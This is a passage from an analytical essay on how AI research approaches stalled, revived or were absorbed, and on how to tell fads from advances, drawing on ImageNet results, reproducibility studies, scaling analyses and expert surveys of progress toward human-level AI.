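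A straight boundary has the same limit as a single-layer perceptron, but extra features overcome it. For example, a straight boundary cannot identify when exactly one of two inputs is on. With the product of the inputs, *x*₁*x*₂, as a third feature, the rule *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ > 0.5 is correct in all four cases. A mathematical shortcut called a kernel lets the machine use enormous numbers of such combinations without computing each one.

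In practice, people designed the features for images. SIFT, one of the most successful designs, divides a small patch of an image into a four-by-four grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square, which gives 128 numbers. Combining learning with human design worked well on handwritten digits. In tests at Bell Labs in 1998, the best support vector machine had an error rate of 0.8 percent and the best neural networks 0.7 percent. Most people in the field preferred the support vector machine because it was easier to train. According to LeCun and colleagues, researchers widely thought it infeasible for a network to learn good features with little built-in knowledge.

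The ImageNet contest tested how well programs could sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the contest counted an error if none was right.

| Entry | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | Hand-designed features and support vector machines | 28.2% |
| Winner, 2011 | Hand-designed features and support vector machines | 25.8% |
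| Runner-up, 2012 | Hand-designed features and similar classifiers | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Neural network | 15.3% |

Support vector machines appeared in their modern form in the early 1990s, about 20 years before neural networks overtook them in image recognition. Within two years of AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition, almost every leading entry was a neural network. Support vector machines remained in use for a while after neural networks replaced hand-designed features. In 2014, one of the best programs for locating objects in photographs used a neural network to compute the features and support vector machines to classify them. Support vector machines are also still a reasonable choice for small datasets, where a large network has too little to learn from.

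### Five cases compared

The table adds genetic algorithms to the four cases. More of them fit the label "absorbed" than "dead end", although every label except the one for single-layer perceptrons is open to some dispute.

| Approach | What stopped it | What replaced it, with scores | What survives | Label and reason | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | Nobody could train a second layer, and money was short | Symbolic AI by 1969; no common test | Least-mean-squares rule in modems; modern neural networks | Single layer: dead end, by proof. Neural networks: dormant, because they advanced again | In 1969 many took the proof to cover neural networks as a whole |
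| Expert systems | Brittleness and the cost of upkeep | Ordinary software and learned models by about 1990; no common test | Rules in databases, business software and network security | Absorbed, because the rules became a feature of other systems | Senator calls the stand-alone version a dead end |
| Hidden Markov models | Poor description of sounds | Neural networks from about 2011; word error 27.4% to 18.5% | Calculations for lining up sound and text | Absorbed, because neural networks first worked inside them | Many later systems contain no such model |
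| Support vector machines with hand-designed features | Features that did not improve with more data | Neural networks in 2012; error 26.2% to 15.3% | Use on small data sets | Absorbed, because the classifier also worked with learned features | The hand-designed features may be a dead end |
| Genetic algorithms | Too many trials for networks with many weights | Gradient descent in the 1990s; 135 times fewer passes on Kitano's largest network | The outer loop in systems such as AlphaEvolve | Absorbed, because a language model now makes the changes | Evolution strategies, a close relative, returned on their own, which suggests dormancy |

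Hand-designed features are rightly labelled a doubtful case. The error of the best entry using them fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, then rose slightly. This may have been a plateau, but three contests are a short record, and most of the people who might have kept working on such features switched to neural networks.

### Sutton: computing power

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers the best-known explanation of such turnovers. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually win by a large margin. In his account, the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers work as if it were constant, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then plateaus and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs. His examples are Go,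 speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997.

Speech recognition fits Sutton's rule very well. Statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, then neural networks beat those models with more computation and even less built-in knowledge. Image recognition fits too, since learned features beat hand-designed SIFT features. But neural networks for images also had a built-in structure called convolution, which reuses the same weights at every position in the picture. Its designer knew that an object can appear anywhere. Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few such ideas that survived, so his rule allows for some human knowledge but gives no way to tell in advance how much.

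Expert systems only partly fit the pattern. They depended on human knowledge and reached a plateau, but companies abandoned them before any general method could do their work. The rules in R1 and similar systems cost too much to maintain, and ordinary software with its own rules replaced them.

Genetic algorithms fit Sutton's bitter lesson badly. A genetic algorithm needs little more than a way to encode candidates and a way to score them, and it can use any number of processors by scoring more candidates. It is a form of search, one of the two kinds of method that Sutton expects to win. Yet it lost to gradient descent, which gets far more from each unit of computing power when training large networks. The ability to use more computing power is not enough when a rival method uses it so much more efficiently. The bitter lesson would not have helped a forecaster in 1995 choose between genetic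 algorithms and neural networks, because both are general methods.

The claim that general methods win in the long run also has no timetable. Perceptrons were a general learning method, and programs built on hand-written symbols displaced them for more than 15 years. This doesn't refute a claim about the long run, but someone who bet on neural networks in 1969 would have reached retirement age before being proved right.

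### Hooker: available hardware

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) explains the delay differently. She says that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which involves millions of independent multiplications. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled instructions one after another and spent much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, could do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s.

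Graphics processors greatly reduced the hardware that neural networks needed. Hooker compares a 2012 project at Google, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with a project a year later that did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. She also dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, well before it became famous, and concludes that most of the necessary algorithms existed for decades before the hardware did. The perceptron's hardware supports her conclusion, since its 512 motor-driven weights took up a room. At that size, AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights would have needed well over 100,000 rooms.

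The 2012 result depended on 1.2 million labelled photographs as well as on hardware, and nobody could have assembled such a collection before the web. Neural networks could read bank cheques well in the 1990s without graphics processors, because digits are small images and there are only ten of them.

Expert systems don't fit this explanation well, because they collapsed even though their hardware suited them as well as any approach's hardware has. Symbolics, Texas Instruments and others built workstations for Lisp, the language in which most of the rule-processing software ran, and sold them with excellent programming tools. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun then overtook the Lisp machines, because a much larger market paid for their development. Hooker argues convincingly that Lisp helped symbolic AI stay popular for so long. That may explain why expert systems rose,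 but they collapsed because their rules were brittle and expensive to maintain.

The Lisp machines show that an approach can also lead to new hardware built for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers more generally to write algorithms for machines that do not exist yet and so create a market for them. This is hard because, by Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays only if people still use the approach about three years later. Manufacturers therefore prefer to serve methods that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips are now tuned for transformers, the design behind most language models, and that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps, may be neglected as a result.

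A strict test of the hardware lottery would check whether a losing idea would have won on different hardware. Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. Neural networks eventually got something like this test when they were tried on different hardware, but most losing ideas have not.

### Olazaran: argument and funding

Olazaran, a sociologist of science, argues that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, and that a controversy ends when one side gathers more allies than the other. These allies include colleagues, funding agencies and machines. In his view, people come to regard the winning side as technically superior because it won.

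Part of his case is strong. Many researchers wrongly took Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer machines as evidence against all neural networks, when symbolic AI had ARPA's money and privileged access to digital computers. Papert (1988) also admitted to "some hostility" behind his and Minsky's research and said that they wanted to stop neural networks from absorbing money and effort. He complained that the field had treated their book as proof that all neural networks were bad, although by his count more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do.

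But Olazaran's interviews weaken the stronger claim that argument and funding decided the outcome. Widrow told him he left the field because he could not train a second layer and his adaptive antennas worked so well. Researchers from the Stanford Research Institute said much the same, although money was also running out there. These people believed in neural networks but stopped working on them several years before the book appeared. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought that even a large grant would have achieved little with the components of the time. Yovits had a reason to defend his old decisions, but the room full of motors suggests he was right. Argument and funding explain much better why so few people returned to the problem in the 1970s than why nobody had solved it in the 1960s.

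The change in image recognition does not fit this account well. Before 2012 neural networks had few allies in computer vision, where most researchers ignored them. AlexNet then beat the runner-up by almost 11 percentage points on photographs whose labels the contestants could not see, and its opponents changed methods within two years because of that result. A sociologist could reply that people accepted the result only because they had already agreed to trust the contest. That is true, and it is a good reason to hold contests. Funding still played a smaller part. LeCun and colleagues credit a Canadian research institute with bringing together the small group that revived deep networks around 2006, and without such patient support there might have been no winning entry.

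### Limits of the evidence

All five approaches are in the table because they are famous, and most are famous because of what happened later. This makes revival and absorption look more common than they are. Suppose 50 approaches stalled between 1960 and 2000, three later revived, and historians wrote about those three and two others. A reader of the histories would put the chance of revival at 60 percent, when it was 6 percent. Nobody has compiled a full list of stalled approaches, so the actual rate of revival is unknown.

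These cases are also not independent. Neural networks overtook hidden Markov models and support vector machines within about a year of each other, with some of the same people from Hinton's group at Toronto involved both times, and the revival of perceptrons is part of the same history. Three of Sutton's four examples (Go, speech and vision) also end with neural networks. The apparently long run of evidence for learning with more computation may therefore owe much to one very successful approach.

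Much of the record comes from people whose approaches prevailed. Sutton works on learning, which his essay favours, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote about the years of neglect after they had become leaders of the field. Accounts also change when a different approach prevails. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) re-examines the claim that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be hopeless. Olazaran argues that this account resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its acceptance as the legitimate approach, and that researchers rewrote it after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert, who disliked his role in both versions, said openly that he was not a neutral observer.

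Approaches can also be hard to recognize when they survive under a new name. Widrow's group first called its device an "adaptive linear neuron", then changed the last word to "element" when neurons went out of fashion. A historian who searched the engineering journals of the 1970s for neural networks would have missed the most widely used one. Expert systems that became business logic are equally easy to overlook, so some approaches that look like dead ends may have been absorbed into other work.

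The largest gap in the record is the approaches that failed quietly. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution, dominated the main American AI conference in 1990, according to Senator. It rarely appears in popular histories of AI because it had no dramatic fall or return. Capsule networks may be a more recent example. Hinton and others designed them in 2017 to handle rotated objects and the relation of parts to wholes better than ordinary image networks. Hooker reports that they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most laboratories use. It is still unclear whether they were a poor idea or just an unlucky one, and it may stay unclear because few people work on them.

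## Publication counts and repeated tests as ways to tell a fad from an advance

Very few researchers work on capsule networks, but it is unclear how much that should count against them. Popularity is the easiest evidence for a forecaster to get, because anyone can count papers or conference tickets. Re-running published methods against a simple, well-tuned baseline takes far more work and often leads to a different conclusion.

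### Counting papers and people

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words for MIT Technology Review. She downloaded the abstract of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a free online archive, up to 18 November 2018, and tracked how often particular words appeared each year. Three trends stood out:

- By the early 2000s, researchers had moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. Among the hundred most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most.
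- Neural networks took off in the early 2010s. Through the 1990s and 2000s they had competed steadily with Bayesian networks (which link uncertain beliefs by probabilities), support vector machines, Markov methods and evolutionary algorithms.
- Reinforcement learning rose in the last few years of the count, after AlphaGo, a program trained with it, beat leading human players at Go.

Hao noted that the archive's AI section begins in 1993 and holds a fraction of the field's work. The archive also has separate sections for machine learning, computer vision, and neural and evolutionary computing, so the count probably missed many papers by specialists in the approaches being counted. Word counts are also crude because "network" appears in papers on Bayesian networks, and an abstract that attacks a method adds to its total.

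Records of conference attendance go back further. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. He gives no head counts, and the mix of meetings changed over that period. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but about a dozen specialised ones shared it by the time attendance recovered. The main neural network conference began in 1987 and by the 2010s was much larger than the American AI association's meeting. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. Attendance at meetings with "artificial intelligence" in their names would therefore have been a poor measure of the field's progress.

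Books show a similar slump. In an earlier column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Haigh used Google's count of phrases in a large collection of English texts. In the late 1980s, "expert systems" appeared as often as "artificial intelligence". By 2010, two years before AlexNet, mentions of "artificial intelligence" had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still falling. The decline may not have been worldwide, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

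### What attention would have predicted in 1995 and 2005

In 1995, a forecaster who judged approaches by the attention they received could not have chosen between genetic algorithms and neural networks, because both were fashionable and neither dominated Hao's count. Haigh's recollection of his department at Manchester slightly favours neural networks, since he remembers only a rumour that a postdoc somewhere was working on genetic algorithms. But the department mostly taught symbolic AI and expert systems, so a forecaster who counted teaching hours would have picked neither.

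By 2005, attention was a misleading guide to which technique would succeed. Hao names support vector machines as the leading technique of the 2000s, but neural networks overtook them in image recognition in 2012. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, told her that in 2011 people would have laughed at the idea of deep learning (training networks with many layers) being on the front pages of newspapers.

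Experts were no quicker than the wider field to tell a fad from an advance. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt had succeeded. Edward Feigenbaum won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for expert systems in 1994, after their market had collapsed. No one won the award for AI work again until 2011.

Betting against the current favourite is no better a rule. Hao lists a different leader for each period: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. On that list, each of the first five leaders lost its place. Domingos reasoned that the 2020s should be no different and that the era of deep learning might soon end, but it had not ended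 by late 2026. The list also depends partly on how Hao labelled the decades. Knowledge-based systems were themselves symbolic, and her count shows no clear leader in the 1990s or 2000s.

Mentions of an approach mostly rose after it had succeeded. Mentions of neural networks climbed after the ImageNet result, and those of reinforcement learning after AlphaGo. A count can therefore confirm that a field has changed direction, but it is little help in predicting the change. A steep rise can also come just before a collapse, as it did with expert systems.

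### Search engines and improvements that did not add up

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, can compare results across many years more easily than researchers in most of AI. Since the 1990s they have shared standard collections of documents and queries, with human judgements of which documents are relevant.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered results on these collections from two leading conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. Many papers claimed significant improvements. But *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), a summary of the same work, reported "no overall gain in absolute retrieval effectiveness" over the period.

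Researchers who compare their work with weak baselines can publish a series of real gains without improving on the best available system. Suppose that system scores 0.30. One paper improves a poor system from 0.22 to 0.25, and the next improves another from 0.23 to 0.26. Each gain is about 13 percent and may be real, but after ten such papers the best available system still scores 0.30.

Neural networks arrived in the field in the 2010s, and Lin (2018) complained that researchers still compared their results only with baselines that suited them. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) followed up with an experiment in which five recent neural models each re-ordered the results of a strong, well-tuned keyword-matching method. Only one of the five improved them significantly. The best results on the test collection were about ten years old, and no recent paper, neural or otherwise,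 had come close. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a later survey, another team tested more neural methods in 2020, using completely different code, and reached the same conclusion.

By then Lin had publicly recanted. In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written a year after his complaint, he said that the previous months had brought a great deal of exciting progress. The progress came from transformers that read a query and a document together. Their developers had first trained them on large amounts of general text. It was still true that four of the five models in the 2019 test had failed to beat the baseline significantly. But anyone who concluded from that test that neural networks had little to offer search would have been wrong within about a year.

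### Recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, books or products based on what people chose before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods presented at four conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could get only seven to run with reasonable effort from the original code and data. They compared these seven, on the original data, with much simpler methods, trying 35 settings for each simple method and keeping the best. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a tuned linear model.

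One of those simple methods recommends items that are similar to the ones a person has already chosen. If the data record only whether someone chose an item, the similarity of two items is

similarity = *s* / (√(*a* × *b*) + *h*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who chose each item, *s* is the number who chose both, and *h* is a setting that penalises thin evidence. Take two films with three viewers each, two of them in common. With *h* = 0 their similarity is 2/3. Two obscure films with a single viewer each, the same person, get a perfect 1, although that may easily be a coincidence. With *h* = 3 the scores become 2/6 and 1/4, and the better-supported pair comes first.

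This small setting matters because one of the neural methods, Collaborative Memory Networks, originally beat a version of the simple method that lacked the penalty. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues repeated the comparison with the simple method properly tuned. The figures below are the share of cases in which an item held back from the data appeared among the top five recommendations.

| Data | Neural method | Tuned similarity method | Same popular items for everyone |
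|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.180 |
| Pinterest | 0.687 | 0.697 | 0.167 |
| Epinions | 0.420 | 0.382 | 0.543 |

The neural method is about as good as the simple one on the first two data sets, but much more complicated. On the third, it does clearly better than the similarity method, but both do worse than a list of bestsellers, a baseline the original paper left out.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Simple methods beat the methods in eight of the 12. When the team added older non-neural learning methods, only one neural method was clearly better than all of them, and only on one data set. The 14 papers the team could not reproduce may contain better methods, although there is no particular reason to expect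 it. The tests used public data, and companies with far larger records might get different results.

### Pruning and metaphors

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by removing weights. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reviewed 81 papers but could not tell which methods worked best. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier one, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of data and network, and the most common combination appeared in just 22 papers. Three papers gave different figures for the number of operations needed to run AlexNet on an image: 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion. Some methods were also reinventions. A popular 2015 paper reintroduced the removal of the smallest weights, which another researcher had described in 1989.

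Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks themselves, using four common rules of thumb and random removal. They didn't copy published methods faithfully, so the study doesn't show how many of those methods would survive a fair test. It does show how easily a comparison can mislead. Removing the smallest weights layer by layer never beat removing the smallest weights anywhere in the network when both rules started from the same trained network, but it appeared to win when it started from a different copy.

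Many of the papers confirm that pruning works, but it remained unclear whether recent methods were better than older ones. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, the science writer John Horgan cited a study, apparently this one, as finding "no clear evidence of performance improvements" over ten years. He listed it with the work on search and recommendation among signs that AI was stalling, which blurred the difference between a literature too disorganised to measure progress and a field that has made none.

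Search methods named after nature have a similar problem. In *Metaheuristics – the metaphor exposed* (2015), the optimisation researcher Kenneth Sörensen criticised the many "novel" methods based on the behaviour of insects, musicians and almost anything else. He argued that the metaphors often hid a lack of new ideas. His check, which takes little effort, is to describe a method without its metaphor and see whether anything new is left. Harmony search, for example, imitates musicians who improvise together. It keeps a list of good "harmonies", builds a new one from notes in the list, shifts some notes slightly, and drops the worst harmony. In ordinary terms, this is a population, recombination, mutation and selection, which are also the parts of a genetic algorithm. Dennis Weyland had already argued in 2010 that harmony search was a special case of evolution strategies. Sörensen's paper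 is an argument, not an experiment, so it contains no count of how many methods pass or fail the check.

### Counts, and newer tests

| Subject | Published methods re-run | Methods that beat the tuned baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2009 | None; a survey of reported results | No count; no overall gain in a decade |
| Search, 2019 | 5 | 1 |
| Recommenders, 2019 | 7 of 18 | 1 against simple methods, none consistently against a linear model |
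| Recommenders, extended study | 12 of 26, including the same 7 | 4 against simple methods, 1 against all non-neural methods |
| Pruning, 2020 | None; five generic rules | No count |

These numbers come from subfields where somebody already suspected a problem, so they are a poor guide to AI research in general, but they do show that publication at a leading conference is weak evidence of an advance.

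Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that weak baselines are still common. Evolutionary methods lost some or all of their lead when Gideoni and colleagues compared them with simple rivals and when Qiu and colleagues added stronger ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), researchers had long considered plain gradient descent inherently worse for training transformers than Adam, the variant most developers use, but a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues found that the gap was very small with the right settings. Unlike the recommender studies, none of these studies re-ran a long list of published methods.

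### Gains that small tests miss

A tuned baseline protects against false advances, but a test that uses little computation can also reject a real one. Gundlach and colleagues studied this by training transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, at several sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 29 million for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. To reach the same error as a transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation for a loose target and 29 times as much for a stricter one.

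The ratio grows because the two error curves have different slopes. Suppose that, above some floor that no model can get below, the old method's error is *a* × *C*^(−*α*) and the new method's is *b* × *C*^(−*β*), where *C* is the amount of computation. Setting the errors equal and solving for the computation that each needs gives

gain = (*a* / *b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*)

Here *C* is the old method's computation. If the slopes *α* and *β* are the same, the gain is constant and a small test will measure it. If *β* is larger, the gain grows with *C*. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew by about 63 percent a year while the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Those rates imply an exponent of about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 2.2.

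A new method might have the same exponent as the old one but do worse in a small test, where it needs twice the computation, a "gain" of 0.5.

| Computation, relative to the test | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 26 |

A researcher with one small computer would reasonably drop a method that pulls ahead only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, but the transformer is not an example, because it was already ahead at the smallest scale they tested.

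Most of the other changes they tried did not become more useful with size. When they removed several refinements made since 2017 from a modern transformer, such as better ways of representing word order, they found that the refinements had helped by about the same factor at every size. The changes also helped less in combination than their separate effects implied, much as in information retrieval. Multiplying the separate effects of all the changes since the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

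Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at the computing budgets of 2023. The switch to early transformers contributes 352-fold, a better division of the budget between model size and data contributes 3.7-fold, and the rest comes from changes whose effect does not depend on scale. The total is uncertain because the fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times that. The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline, because few people have worked out how best to enlarge one, and better settings could narrow the gap.

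An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found instead that changing slopes explained almost none of the progress. It fitted curves to results that many developers had published over the years. It covers much larger models, but newer methods and larger budgets arrived together in its data, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues controlled their experiments but ran them at small scale. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows, but the 352-fold figure is a guess about how far the growth continues.

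*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but explains it differently. Computing budgets were growing quickly, so researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale. With fixed budgets, they might have found methods that help small models more. If so, the pattern is due as much to what researchers were looking for as to the nature of good algorithms, and it might not hold if budgets stopped growing.

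The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of baseline. In one example, a series of ever larger transformers all use the same refinement, mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so against that baseline the rate of progress is zero. A forecaster who extrapolates from the comparison with LSTMs could therefore predict rapid progress for a field that has stopped finding anything new.

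### Five tests

These studies suggest five tests for a forecaster who wants to know whether an approach is a fad:

1. **Its gain survives a tuned baseline.** Most of the neural recommenders failed here.
2. **Its gain grows with computing power.** The transformer's did, at least over the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured.
3. **It carries over to other tasks.** A method that wins on one data set, like the best of the 12 recommenders, may just suit that data.
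4. **Outsiders can reproduce it.** More than half of the recommender papers failed before anyone could even compare scores.
5. **Its explanation has itself passed a test.** A metaphor is not an explanation, and a reason that sounds convincing may predict the wrong winner.

A forecaster in 1995 could have applied all five with the evidence then available.

| Test | Genetic algorithms | Neural networks |
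|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | Mostly failed: simple hill climbers did as well or better on several problems | Unclear: digit recognition did well in trials, but that is not a comparison with a tuned rival |
| Computing power | Failed for training networks: Kitano's runs stalled at higher errors as the networks grew | Hardly tested: computers and data sets were too small |
| Other tasks | Partly passed: many uses, but each needed its own encoding | Partly passed: one training procedure for many problems, but the practical successes were narrow |
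| Outsiders | Failed for the claim to beat backpropagation: Montana and Davis's data were not public, and Kitano found the opposite on public problems | Passed for the training procedure, which other groups used on public problems |
| Explanation | Failed its first direct test, the Royal Road experiments | Partly passed: the gradient calculation is exact, but nobody knew how serious local minima would be |

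Neural networks do better on these tests, mainly because genetic algorithms do badly. Only one of the five entries for neural networks is a clear pass, and it concerns whether the training procedure worked, not how much it could eventually achieve. A cautious forecaster would have lowered the odds on genetic algorithms and stayed very unsure about neural networks. That would have been a better forecast than Hillis's, but still far from a prediction of machine translation. This comparison also makes the tests look slightly better than they are, because anyone who draws them up in 2026 already knows which approach won.

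### Where the tests give the wrong answer

Ten years later, the same tests would probably have favoured support vector machines over neural networks, because support vector machines had almost matched the best networks on handwritten digits and were easier to train. Only the second test could have distinguished the two methods, and nobody ran it on a million photographs until about 2010.

Expert systems would have done well on these tests in the mid-1980s. MYCIN had done about as well as doctors in a blind comparison. Its developers had removed the medical rules and reused the rest of the program, EMYCIN, for other subjects, which looks like a pass on the third test. The Digital Equipment Corporation said its expert systems saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, and few other companies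 could afford that. The second test might have raised a doubt, since a faster computer does not write new rules, but none of the five tests measures the cost of upkeep.

The second test can also lead to the opposite mistake. In 1995 it counted heavily against evolution strategies, which later succeeded on video games and in fine-tuning. A failed test applies only to the task and the version of the method tested, as Lin found with search.

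A forecaster should not treat an untested approach as a failed one. Sutton's argument about computing power implies that the second test should count most, but it is also the test that people can least often run in time. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computing power make improvements harder to discover as well as to use.

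## Surveys that ask how far each subfield has come

Re-running a method against a tuned rival shows which is better, but not how much of the problem is left. People who have worked on the problem for decades might know. Robin Hanson, now an economist, did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to a conference on reasoning with probabilities and compared the field with how it was when he left. In *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012), he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Hanson kept asking experts the same question until 2017, and told them to judge their subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier.

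### Turning a fraction into a date

Let *f* be the share of the distance that a subfield has covered in twenty years. If it keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, and twenty of those have already passed:

years remaining = 20/*f* − 20

An answer of 5 percent gives 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years, and 10 percent gives 180. The formula is very sensitive to small differences between low answers. An answer of 2 percent gives 980 years and 1 percent gives 1,980, although hardly anyone could tell 1 percent from 2 percent by reflecting on a career.

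AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which it later extended. This is a selection.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
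| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | – | None |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing down | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up | 180 |
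| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

Mitchell wrote the textbook on genetic algorithms. Hanson asked only about 15 people, at conferences, closed workshops and a private event, including one after a talk he gave himself. Some answers are hard to reconcile. Faltings and Kautz both said that programs had reached human level twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling). Rossi, who worked on much the same subject, put progress at 10 percent and slowing. Presumably they had different tasks in mind.

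Estimating when human-level AI will arrive also requires a rule for combining the subfields. AI Impacts used the median, which amounts to assuming that human-level AI arrives when half the subfields have reached human level. Hanson thought it would take longer, because a broadly capable AI would probably need human-level ability in most subfields. The wait would be about 4,000 years if it needed every subfield in the table, but 80 years, based on Cardie's answer, if good language processing were enough.

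### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put a similar question to a much larger group, researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a share of the distance from that starting point to software with roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in it.

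AI Impacts analysed the answers in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, where HLAI stands for human-level AI. It used Hanson's calculation but replaced his twenty years with the number of years each person had spent in their area. If someone with ten years in an area answered 20 percent, the whole distance would take 50 years, leaving 40 from 2016. AI Impacts counted from 2020, so it subtracted another four years to get 36. It used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out four that put progress at 100 percent or more.

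| Group | People | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, 2012 to 2017 | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Broad areas, such as "machine learning" | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow areas, such as "robotics" | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

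The 372 years in the first row come from an answer of 5 percent given in 2012, since 400 − 20 − 8 = 372.

In the last two rows, people who answered for machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date for human-level performance than people who answered for one part of it. This is odd, because if the whole field reaches human level, its parts should have done so too. AI Impacts noticed this and had no explanation. The two groups also add up to 139 people, more than the 107 in the analysis, so either some people are in both groups or one of the counts is wrong. The 12-year difference is therefore weak evidence of anything.

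### Experienced and newer respondents

Experience has a much larger effect. Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that his sample might imply longer waits because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts applied the same filter to the 2016 answers, the median rose from 36 years to 142. That is still well below 372, and it is based on answers from eight people.

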